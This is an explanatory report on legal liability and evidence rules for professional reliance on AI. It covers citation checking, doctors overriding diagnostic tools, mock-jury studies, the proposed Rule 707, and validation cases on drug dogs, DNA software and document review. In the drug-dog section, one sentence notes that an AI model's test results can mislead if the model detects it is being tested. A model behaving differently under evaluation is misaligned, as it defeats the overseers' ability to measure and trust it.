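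These results do not transfer directly to lawyers, because a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case, while a radiologist who doubts a suggestion can only look at the same image again. But people often skip even easy checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 citations to work that does not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, although anyone could have searched for the titles.

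Software can help, but it has limits too. Williams describes a 2026 test in which AI systems that check citations in legal briefs reliably found non-existent cases, but not misrepresentations of real ones. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer who must dismiss more than half of the alerts may well stop reading them carefully.

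If a log shows that reviewers approved 98% of outputs, the system may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving outputs without checking them. A deployer can find out which by occasionally putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30%, human review removes less than a third of errors of that kind. The planted errors should include omissions, since a test using only fake citations would make the reviewers look better than they are.

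### Error rates nobody has measured

James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appeal court and the University at Buffalo, published the most direct criticism of these rules in July 2026. He reviewed the rules, ethics opinions, reports and training materials on AI that apply to New York's courts, which repeatedly call for evidence of how often the tools fail. For example, training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a bar association report tells legal aid organisations to set baselines that include error rates.

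According to Williams, sensible reliance requires three figures for each tool and task: how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. Published studies only partly cover how often tools fail. One found that general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58–82% of questions about case law, and another found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. Both tested older models on particular sets of questions, and neither graded how serious the errors were or how easy they were to spot. The state bar association accepts that independent benchmarks are not available.

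Williams thinks institutions fill this gap by writing policies, ordering training, running small private trials and requiring someone to sign a form. These procedures are easy to audit, but none of them shows how often the tool is wrong. The work also falls to those poorly equipped to do it, such as a legal aid office that has to invent its own test.

His *Withers* example is less convincing. He points out that the firm's policy required lawyers to verify the output but didn't specify how much verification the tool and task required. But the city's lawyer had not verified anything, even by looking up the cases, so a table of error rates would not have helped.

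A lawyer doesn't need an error rate to decide whether to look up a citation. Suppose the lookup costs $5 of the lawyer's time and a fake case would lead to a $3,500 fine, as it did for the city's lawyer. Under Learned Hand's formula, the lookup is worthwhile if more than one citation in 700 is fake, even before counting the damage to the lawyer's career and the client's case. A federal court in Oregon treated checking citations with a reliable service as the obvious solution, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Williams himself accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools.

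His argument is much stronger for omissions. If redoing the research costs $2,000 and a missed authority would cost the client $50,000, the formula requires the extra work only if the tool misses such an authority more than 4% of the time. Nobody can currently tell a lawyer whether a particular tool does so in one brief in ten or one in a thousand. Harvey's test is a start, but Harvey sells the product, and the test mostly covers federal cases.

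Courts can therefore enforce the duty to check citations quite strictly without waiting for better evidence. It would be much harder to judge a lawyer who looked up every case but missed an important argument, because the signature on the filing shows only that the lawyer reviewed it, not how likely the review was to catch the mistake.

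## Following, overriding or declining to use an AI system

A doctor who disagrees with diagnostic software often has no quick way to find out which diagnosis is right, and has to treat the patient in the meantime. The patient may later sue whether the doctor follows the software or overrides it.

### Who is liable when the doctor and the system disagree

There are four possible outcomes, and normally only two of them lead to a claim:

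| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | No error, so normally no claim | The doctor, if following it was careless; the hospital; possibly the developer |
| The doctor overrode it | The doctor, if overriding it was careless; the hospital | The doctor avoided the error, so normally no claim |

The hospital appears twice because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). When making the decision, the doctor does not know which column applies. A court should judge the decision on what the doctor knew at the time, but the court also knows the outcome.

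Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers a doctor who follows a diagnostic tool that has failed to flag a brain tumour. The doctor orders no further tests, and the delay causes irreversible harm. Berz thinks relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance to the NHS, had recommended it. The doctor's position would be weaker if they had used the tool outside its intended scope, used it on a type of patient for whom it had not been validated, or ignored symptoms that contradicted its output. If a mistake could be fatal and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its answer, the doctor may have to investigate further anyway. Berz's article does not cover generative AI.

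If the doctor's reliance was reasonable, the negligence claim against the doctor fails. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that the patient may then have to sue whoever developed or supplied the tool. That could be difficult in England, where strict liability for defective products (liability without proof of carelessness) covers tangible goods. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce thinks it will not cover most software supplied as a service. To prove negligence instead, the patient needs information about how the tool works. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns that the parties may also blame each other (Guardian, reproduced by Patient Safety Learning).

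Doctors have the opposite worry. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, has warned British ministers that doctors could become the "liability sink" for AI's mistakes (also reported by Patient Safety Learning). Both fears are reasonable. Patients who find it too hard to prove that software was defective have a reason to sue the doctor or hospital instead, even if the doctor did little wrong.

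Overriding a correct output can be just as harmful. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes 53 patients in whose chest X-rays an AI system flagged an abnormality but the radiologist reported none. They waited a median of 106 days for a cancer diagnosis, significantly longer than patients for whom the AI system and radiologist agreed. The researchers think some of the 53 could have been diagnosed earlier.

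A patient's lawyer would certainly show the court the flag. But these patients all turned out to have cancer, so the figure does not show how often radiologists were right to dismiss a flag. In Berz's mammogram example, 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test flags 90% of those who do and 9% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women, it flags nine with cancer and about 89 without. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right about 91% of the time but would miss nine cancers.

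If a jury heard only that the tool catches 90% of cancers and had flagged this one, it would get a misleading impression of the radiologist, so the defence should also present the tool's false alarm rate. That rate does not excuse ignoring the flag, because a flagged scan has a 9% chance of showing cancer, which is high enough to justify another look.

Interviews in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of X-ray software in the NHS, suggest that radiologists soon became comfortable overriding the software, although some were slightly wary at first. This was partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software did not have. That is a good reason to override the software, and a court could understand it.

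### What mock jurors think

In many American malpractice cases, a jury decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors might react to a doctor's use of AI. In March 2020 they surveyed about 2,000 US adults, chosen to represent the population, and analysed 1,356 responses after excluding the rest, mostly from people who failed comprehension questions.

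Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher ratings suggested a lower risk of liability.

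Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. They added 248 German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. These are the average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received:

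| Who gave the ratings | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US laypeople, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the system's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the normal dose on the system's advice therefore got a better rating than one who gave the normal dose against it. Legal scholars had expected the reverse, since malpractice law traditionally protects doctors who follow standard practice.

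The later American results had the same pattern, but the system's agreement raised ratings by only 0.42 points. Ratings for accepting and rejecting the unusual advice no longer differed significantly. Public attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed, since the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants. In all four groups, doctors got the lowest rating for rejecting the system's advice to give the standard dose.

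The German physicians gave high ratings throughout, and they rated following the system's advice as highly when it recommended an unusual dose as when it recommended the standard one. The result is rough because only about 60 physicians saw each version, but it suggests that court-appointed experts may not be much more suspicious of AI advice than jurors are.

Unlike real jurors, the participants did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case. The experiments also covered only cases that ended in harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the AI's advice would injure the patient may reduce the risk of a lawsuit by rejecting it, because an unharmed patient has nothing to sue over. Their study also had no group in which the doctor worked without AI, so it cannot show whether having the system lowers a doctor's risk of liability.

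### A model of when checking pays

If jurors tend to favour doctors who follow the system, a doctor worried about lawsuits might stop checking its answers. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, use a simple model to work out when that would be legally safer. They start with an "Oracle", a system that gives answers without reasons. In the model, a doctor who agrees with the Oracle is not liable if it is right, and shares liability with the manufacturer if it is wrong. A doctor who disagrees bears full liability if it is right and none if it is wrong.

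If a doctor who agrees with the Oracle bears half the loss when both are wrong, agreeing costs the doctor less than disagreeing whenever the Oracle is right more than a third of the time. The paper calls strategic agreement a form of defensive medicine, meaning treatment decisions that protect the doctor rather than the patient. But the calculation uses the Oracle's accuracy across all patients. A competent doctor disagrees with only some outputs, and the Oracle may be right much less often in those cases.

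The second system, an "AI Colleague", explains its answers. Here the doctor bears the full liability L for every error, and can either always agree or check each output independently. The model has three variables, each between 0 and 1:

- p is the system's accuracy.
- E is its explainability, with 1 for a perfect explanation.
- k is the doctor's diligence compared with that of a perfectly diligent doctor.

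Always agreeing costs the doctor (1 − p)L on average, because every wrong output becomes the doctor's error. A doctor who checks catches a share kpE of the wrong outputs, but also rejects a share (1 − k)(1 − pE) of the right ones. The expected liability from checking is therefore

(1 − kpE)(1 − p)L + (1 − k)(1 − pE)pL

This is lower than the cost of always agreeing only if

k > (1 − pE) / ((1 − p)E + 1 − pE)

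For a system with 90% accuracy and explainability of 0.5, the threshold is 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.92. With 60% accuracy it falls to 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78.

For a doctor with k = 0.8 and 1,000 patients, always agreeing with the 90% system produces 100 errors. In the model, checking would catch 36 of these, but the doctor would also override 99 correct outputs, raising the total to 163. With the 60% system, always agreeing produces 400 errors and checking reduces them to 388, so the doctor should check only the 60% system.

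Checking an accurate system can add errors because the doctor has few wrong outputs to catch and many right ones to reject by mistake. This is true however the doctor's mistakes are modelled. If accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a right one, checking a 90% accurate system reduces the total harm only if the doctor is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. For a 99% accurate system, the doctor must be more than 99 times as likely. In medicine the two errors are often not equally harmful, and checking is more worthwhile if it prevents missed cancers and leads to only a few unnecessary scans.

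Wei and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider explainability as well as accuracy when certifying these systems. With a perfect explanation, the threshold is 0.5 for any system that isn't perfectly accurate. But if the system is very accurate, the explanation has to be very close to perfect to bring the threshold near 0.5. With E at 0.9 and accuracy at 99%, the threshold is still about 0.92.

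Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. One is that doctors find errors more easily when the system is more accurate. The opposite seems at least as likely, because the remaining errors may be in the hardest cases and automation bias may make the doctor less watchful. The model also gives little weight to the doctor's own examination of the patient. If the system is 90% accurate and its explainability is 0.5, even a perfectly diligent doctor in the model catches only 45% of the errors.

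It is too generous to assume that the same perfect doctor never overrides a correct output, since a hard-working junior doctor may lack skill and could easily reject good advice. The model also ignores the time that checking takes. For a doctor with k = 0.95, checking reduces the errors of the 90% system from 100 to 82 per 1,000 patients. If each check took ten minutes, that would be about nine hours of work for every error avoided. This may well be worth it for cancer, but a hospital would have to find the time.

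The most serious problem is the assumption that every error brings full liability, because negligence law excuses some errors. A doctor who examined the scan carefully and reached a wrong but defensible conclusion has a good defence under *Bolam*, while one who approved every output without looking does not. If courts excused all careful errors, checking would be the safer strategy however accurate the system was. The mock jurors' ratings suggest that real juries may judge overrides more harshly than that, so doctors may still feel some pressure to agree with the system.

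Hospitals can reduce that pressure by having doctors form their own view before they see the software's output. Radiology research cited by Wei and colleagues found that doctors judge most independently when the software acts as a second reader in this way. Independent judgment is useful even when the software is better on average. Berz describes a Max Planck study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems beat 85% of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI did better still because people and AI made different mistakes.

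### Recording a disagreement

Notes made on the day of the decision are particularly valuable because, by the time of a trial, people know whether the AI system was right. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how the answer fitted the patient and why they agreed with it. A doctor who overrides an output has at least as much reason to record why.

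Missing records can count against a defendant who had a duty to keep them. Berz compares two English decisions. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, and the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably as a result. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. A hospital that deleted AI logs required by its own policy or regulator would probably be in the same position as the employer in *Keefe*.

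In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) calls for hospital protocols that shield clinicians who override flawed AI recommendations. That would protect the wrong group, since a doctor who rejects bad advice has usually prevented the harm. Doctors need protection when they had good reasons to reject the advice and recorded them, but turned out to be wrong. A hospital can promise to support those doctors and pay any damages, but its protocol cannot stop patients from suing.

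### Refusing a better tool

In May 2024 Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, warned professional negligence lawyers that a doctor who avoids these problems by not using AI at all could also be making a mistake. Professionals have to follow widely recognised practices, and Vos argued in *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (2024) that these would eventually include using AI in every field. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which he chairs, took the same view in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to Legal Futures, the Taskforce would ask whether a competent colleague of similar seniority and expertise ought to have used AI for the same work.

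Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the Taskforce's three examples:

- A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely good at finding tumours and was available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud and anomalies among so many similar transactions that people could not practically review each one.
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

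The auditor's case is the most convincing, because no human could do the same job by working harder. The solicitor has the much lighter duty of raising the possibility, which the client can refuse. The radiologist's case is the hardest to apply, because radiologists employed by a hospital do not usually buy its software. A patient might therefore have a better claim against the NHS trust.

The example also assumes how well the system works and what it costs, the two facts the parties would be most likely to dispute. Vos wondered how courts would decide that a professional may use an AI system that is 99% accurate but not one that is 95% accurate. A court faces the same difficulty when it has to decide whether a system is good enough that refusing to use it was careless.

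*Bolam* would protect the radiologist if a responsible body of colleagues also worked without the system, unless their reasons were illogical under *Bolitho*. Courts occasionally reject such reasons. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), where the court found it illogical not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests when there was a small risk of serious harm. As AI tools become cheaper and more common, radiologists will find it harder to point to responsible colleagues who work without them.

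Berz argues that doctors do not breach their duty merely by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor. The machine may not outperform this doctor, and good average results can hide poor results for types of patient who were rare in its training data. Berz would recognise a duty to use a tool only if regulators had approved it, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and doctors had enough information about its data and limits to judge when it was suitable. A doctor who then refused to use it would have to explain why. The patient's refusal or evidence that the tool was unsuitable for that type of patient would be a good explanation, but general unease would not.

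Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system made it. This condition seems too strict for a tool with very strong evidence behind it. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing every detail of how they work because they trust the trials. Berz replies that AI validation does not yet offer comparable assurance. That is a good reason for caution now, but it would be less persuasive if a tool had passed trials of that quality. The argument about individual skill may help an unusually good radiologist, but a poor one cannot use it because the standard of care is objective.

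Even if refusing the tool was careless, the patient must prove that using it would probably have led to a better outcome. For a missed tumour, experts could run the stored scan through the software version available at the time, provided the vendor still has it. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce expects experts to run similar experiments with prompts. The result may be less clear for a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question. If it suggests the right diagnosis in 13 of 20 attempts, the patient can argue that it would probably have done so at the time. The defendant can reply that English courts are reluctant to accept statistics alone as proof of what caused an injury.

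## What courts accept as proof that a system works

If an expert reruns an old scan through diagnostic software to show that it would have found the tumour, an American judge must decide whether the method is reliable enough before a jury can hear the result. Judges apply rules of evidence that are much older than modern AI, and their rulings contain some of the law's most detailed discussions of what makes test results convincing.

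### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses in federal courts. The party calling the expert has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury (or a judge sitting alone) to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
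- (d) The expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" standard went into the text in 2023. Many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts amendments to the rules.

The usual tests of reliability come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their sons' birth defects on Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The company pointed to more than 30 published studies, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies. Lower courts had excluded this evidence because scientists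 did not generally accept the methods. The Supreme Court thought that test too narrow and suggested several questions:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do any standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

The Court described the list as flexible. The families still lost, because the appeal court excluded their experts again under the new test. In 1999, the Court extended the same approach to engineers and other technical experts.

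The clinic's dosing software would do well on the first question, since anyone with a copy can test it on cases with known answers. Its error rate is available only if somebody has measured it. Peer review is awkward for AI because the vendor may replace a model before a study of it is published. General acceptance can mislead, as it can under *Bolam*, if none of the product's users have tested it.

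An expert who uses AI to form an opinion must satisfy Rule 702 for the AI as well. Using AI can also hurt the expert in front of the jury. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

England has no exact equivalent of *Daubert*, but its criminal practice directions list similar factors, including the validity of an expert's methods and the margin of uncertainty in the results.

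### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not clearly cover an output offered without an expert. As an extreme example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). A more realistic witness is a technician who, in Furman's words, "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. A party can also offer computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness.

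Such evidence still has to be authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the result accurate. This standard is stricter than the English presumption that computers work, but considerably easier to satisfy than Rule 702.

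In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to fill the gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have applied to the same opinion from a witness. The text exempted "simple scientific instruments", as quoted in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). The committee had approved the proposal by eight votes to one. The Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

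The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Above the Law reported that class action plaintiffs' lawyers and in-house company lawyers, who seldom agree, both objected at the January hearing. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argued that the rule would encourage people to offer unreliable AI evidence. It and others worried that parties would take the rule as permission to do without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

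Roth seems right about the law, but it is less clear how often parties offer AI evidence without an expert. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions that way. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be correct, because the search covered only generative AI and judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged.

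### The May 2026 redraft

On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a revised version, which is considerably more specific:

| | 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence, as Congress defined it in a 2020 statute |
| Whether an expert must explain the system | No express requirement | Ordinarily yes, but in exceptional circumstances other proof may be enough |
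| Notice to the other side | None in the rule | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof (judicial notice) |

The middle two changes address real problems with the first text. The change of name may achieve less, because the statutory definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. Fairly ordinary software could fit that definition, and the exemption for simple instruments is gone.

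The committee decided not to publish this version for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft at its autumn meeting and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an American group that campaigns on court procedure, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to discuss what happens after a judge admits the evidence, when the other side may have no expert to cross-examine.

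U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston, but as of early December the committee does not appear to have published what it decided. It next meets in April 2027. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Before the autumn meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

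Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question its source, so the committee's reason could also support Bellin's approach.

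### The questions in the draft note

A draft note attached to the May text lists what judges would normally consider when deciding whether an AI output is reliable. It has no legal force, but it is the closest thing to an official American checklist.

The judge should consider whether the training data represents the relevant population well enough for the output to be accurate. For the Detroit arrest of Robert Williams, the judge would ask how many Black men's faces the software was trained on. Few people outside the developer can examine a large language model's training data. A test on the relevant population is usually better evidence anyway, because a model can perform badly on a group that was well represented in its training data.

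Someone should have validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to those of the case. The note does not define that phrase, and the parties would probably argue about it more than anything else. A face recognition system that does well on passport photographs may do poorly on a blurry still from a shop's camera, and a dosing system that a vendor tested on adults may do poorly when a hospital uses it for children.

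Judges should look at which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Because a language model's answers can vary, exact reproduction may be impossible even with a complete log. A party could instead run the question 100 times on the same version and report how often each answer appeared. This requires access to the old version, which a deployer can secure only by contract before the vendor retires it.

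It matters whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system. The note also raises the question of whether those evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it, for instance through research licences that are "meaningfully available". A licence that forbids publishing unfavourable results would presumably not qualify.

The party relying on the system should have told the other side how and why the process works, in detail comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. Willie Lynch, the Florida defendant who never saw the other faces the search returned, would have had a much better argument under this standard.

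Under the note, when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

The note attributes this problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves, a loose description of machine learning. Developers can only partly explain how most modern AI systems learn from data, so the exception for well-tested systems would probably apply more often than the rule. This is sensible because measured accuracy is better evidence than a plausible explanation, but it makes the quality of the validation study much more important.

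### Admissible evidence and reasonable care

These rules determine what a judge or jury may hear, which is a separate question from whether anyone was negligent. Suppose a clinic never tested its dosing software, but after a patient's overdose an expert tests it thoroughly and finds it very accurate. The expert's results may be admissible, but they are not evidence that the clinic took care beforehand. A clinic that did test carefully may have acted reasonably even if later research shows that the software was unreliable.

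In practice the two overlap a good deal. If the clinic wants an expert to tell a federal jury that its validation was sound, the expert's testimony has to satisfy Rule 702. Judges have also had few chances to rule on AI validation in negligence cases, whereas lawyers have argued about the reliability of tests and machines for decades. The cases on drug-detection dogs, DNA software and the software that lawyers use to search documents are particularly useful.

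### Drug-detection dogs

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court had to decide how to tell whether a drug-detection dog is reliable. A police officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo gave the same signal, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

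Florida's Supreme Court held that the state could not show that Aldo, a drug-detection dog, was reliable without records of his work in the field, including how often he had signalled when no drugs were present. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records are a poor measure because nobody knows for certain whether drugs were present. If a dog walks past a car full of cocaine, the police let the car go and never record the miss. If it signals at a car with no drugs in it, it may have smelled drugs that were there the day before. In a controlled test, the trainers know where the drugs are. A good result in a certification or training programme can therefore be enough to trust the dog, unless the defendant produces evidence that it is unreliable.

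The same is true of many AI systems. A hospital that has used dosing software for a year without complaints may have missed errors, because staff can blame a patient's decline on the illness. But Kagan's argument depends on the right answer staying unknown. When people learn it later, as they do when a patient has a biopsy or a borrower defaults, records from actual use can be better evidence than a test because they cover the actual mix of cases.

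Under *Harris*, defendants can also challenge the tests by arguing that the certifying organisation's standards were too lax, that the officer cued the dog, perhaps unconsciously, or that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. Cueing is a serious problem. In a 2011 experiment by Lit and colleagues, handlers were told that the target scents might be present in rooms that actually contained no drugs or explosives, and they reported alerts in most of the searches. A test is therefore less convincing if the handler knows where the drugs are. An AI model's test results can also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested.

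The case was about probable cause for a search, which requires much less certainty than proof at trial. The Court was also fairly lenient about Aldo's credentials. His certificate had expired about a year before the first stop, but he and Wheetley had kept training every week, and the Court accepted the results of that training. Aldo was still the same dog that had been certified, whereas a new version of a model may behave very differently from the last, so a vendor's certificate for an earlier version would be harder to accept.

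### DNA-mixture software

When several people have touched a gun, a laboratory may find a mixture of their DNA on it. Software can estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the mixture is if a particular suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not. This ratio is not the probability that the suspect touched the gun, which also depends on the other evidence.

Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest in the house of Daniel Gissantaner, whose earlier conviction barred him from owning one. The DNA on the pistol came from three people. A program called STRmix calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was one of them than if he was not, although the laboratory estimated his share at only about 7%.

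The low share was the main difficulty. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president had concluded that research supported such software for mixtures of up to three people, but only if the person in question supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the result. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal appeal court for the region applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed the exclusion. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had been published about STRmix. In one study, its results had pointed to people who were not in the mixture only about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios.

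The appeal court was probably right that the program works well in general, but an average error rate does not show that it works at 7% if most of the test mixtures were easier. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a federal judge in California took the limits of validation more seriously. The developers of another program had validated it for up to four contributors, and the judge excluded its result because the prosecution could not rule out a fifth.

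The facial recognition decision in *Arteaga* drew on *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case in which prosecutors wanted to use a program called TrueAllele. Many validation studies of the program had been published, but its developer was often one of the authors. The developer also considered the source code, the instructions that programmers write, a trade secret. The appeal court ordered disclosure of the code to the defence under a protective order, which would stop the defence's experts from passing it to competitors.

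Developers argue that validation makes examining the code unnecessary, because a test measures accuracy however the program works. This is largely true for common situations, but a test can easily miss a bug that affects only unusual inputs, and someone reading the code may spot it. In New York, a defence expert who examined the code of the city's own DNA program found that it sometimes discarded data without telling the user. Valerie Caproni, the federal judge who ordered the code disclosed, now sits on the committee drafting Rule 707.

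Source code is less useful for a language model. It shows how the model was trained and how it runs, but the model's answers depend on billions of numerical settings that no expert can read like a program. The other side would usually learn more from being allowed to run independent tests on the same version.

### Document-review software

In American litigation each side must hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions of files to search. Since about 2012 courts have accepted software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts which others are relevant. The lawyers review the documents the software ranks highly and leave the rest unread.

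In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early New York case, Judge Andrew Peck approved using software to search for documents. He held that Rule 702 and *Daubert* do not apply to searching for documents, because nobody is offering the software's decisions as evidence at trial. The question is whether the search was reasonable, which makes these cases closer to negligence cases than the rulings on dogs and DNA are. Courts do not expect perfection, partly because human reviewers also miss many documents.

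The usual measure of success is recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found. If there were 10,000 relevant documents and the lawyers found 7,500, recall is 75%. Nobody knows the total, because some relevant documents are in the discarded pile. The lawyers estimate how many by reading a random sample of that pile, which is known as an elusion test.

A January 2018 court order in the *Broiler Chicken* litigation, where buyers accused chicken producers of fixing prices, sets out how to test document-review software. Each side that used such software had to draw a random sample of 3,000 documents from three groups. An expert on the subject then classified them without knowing which group each came from. The court's special master was Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm,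 2025) describes two new rules on AI evidence that she and Grimm, a retired federal judge, had urged Furman's committee to consider.

The calculation is easier to follow with invented totals. Suppose a company starts with a million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sample size | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 40,000 | 500 | 450 | 36,000 |
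| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 60,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Software discarded them unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

The estimated recall is 36,000 ÷ (36,000 + 1,200 + 9,000), or about 78%. The *Broiler Chicken* order described recall of about 70–80% as consistent with, but not proof of, an adequate review. The number and nature of the missed documents also mattered, because a review could find 80% of the relevant emails and still miss an email that proves the conspiracy.

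A vendor could truthfully advertise that only 1% of the discarded documents were relevant, but the pile is so large that this 1% amounts to about a fifth of all the relevant documents. The 1% is also an uncertain estimate, based on finding 20 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, which would put recall between about 70% and 84% even if the other two estimates were exact.

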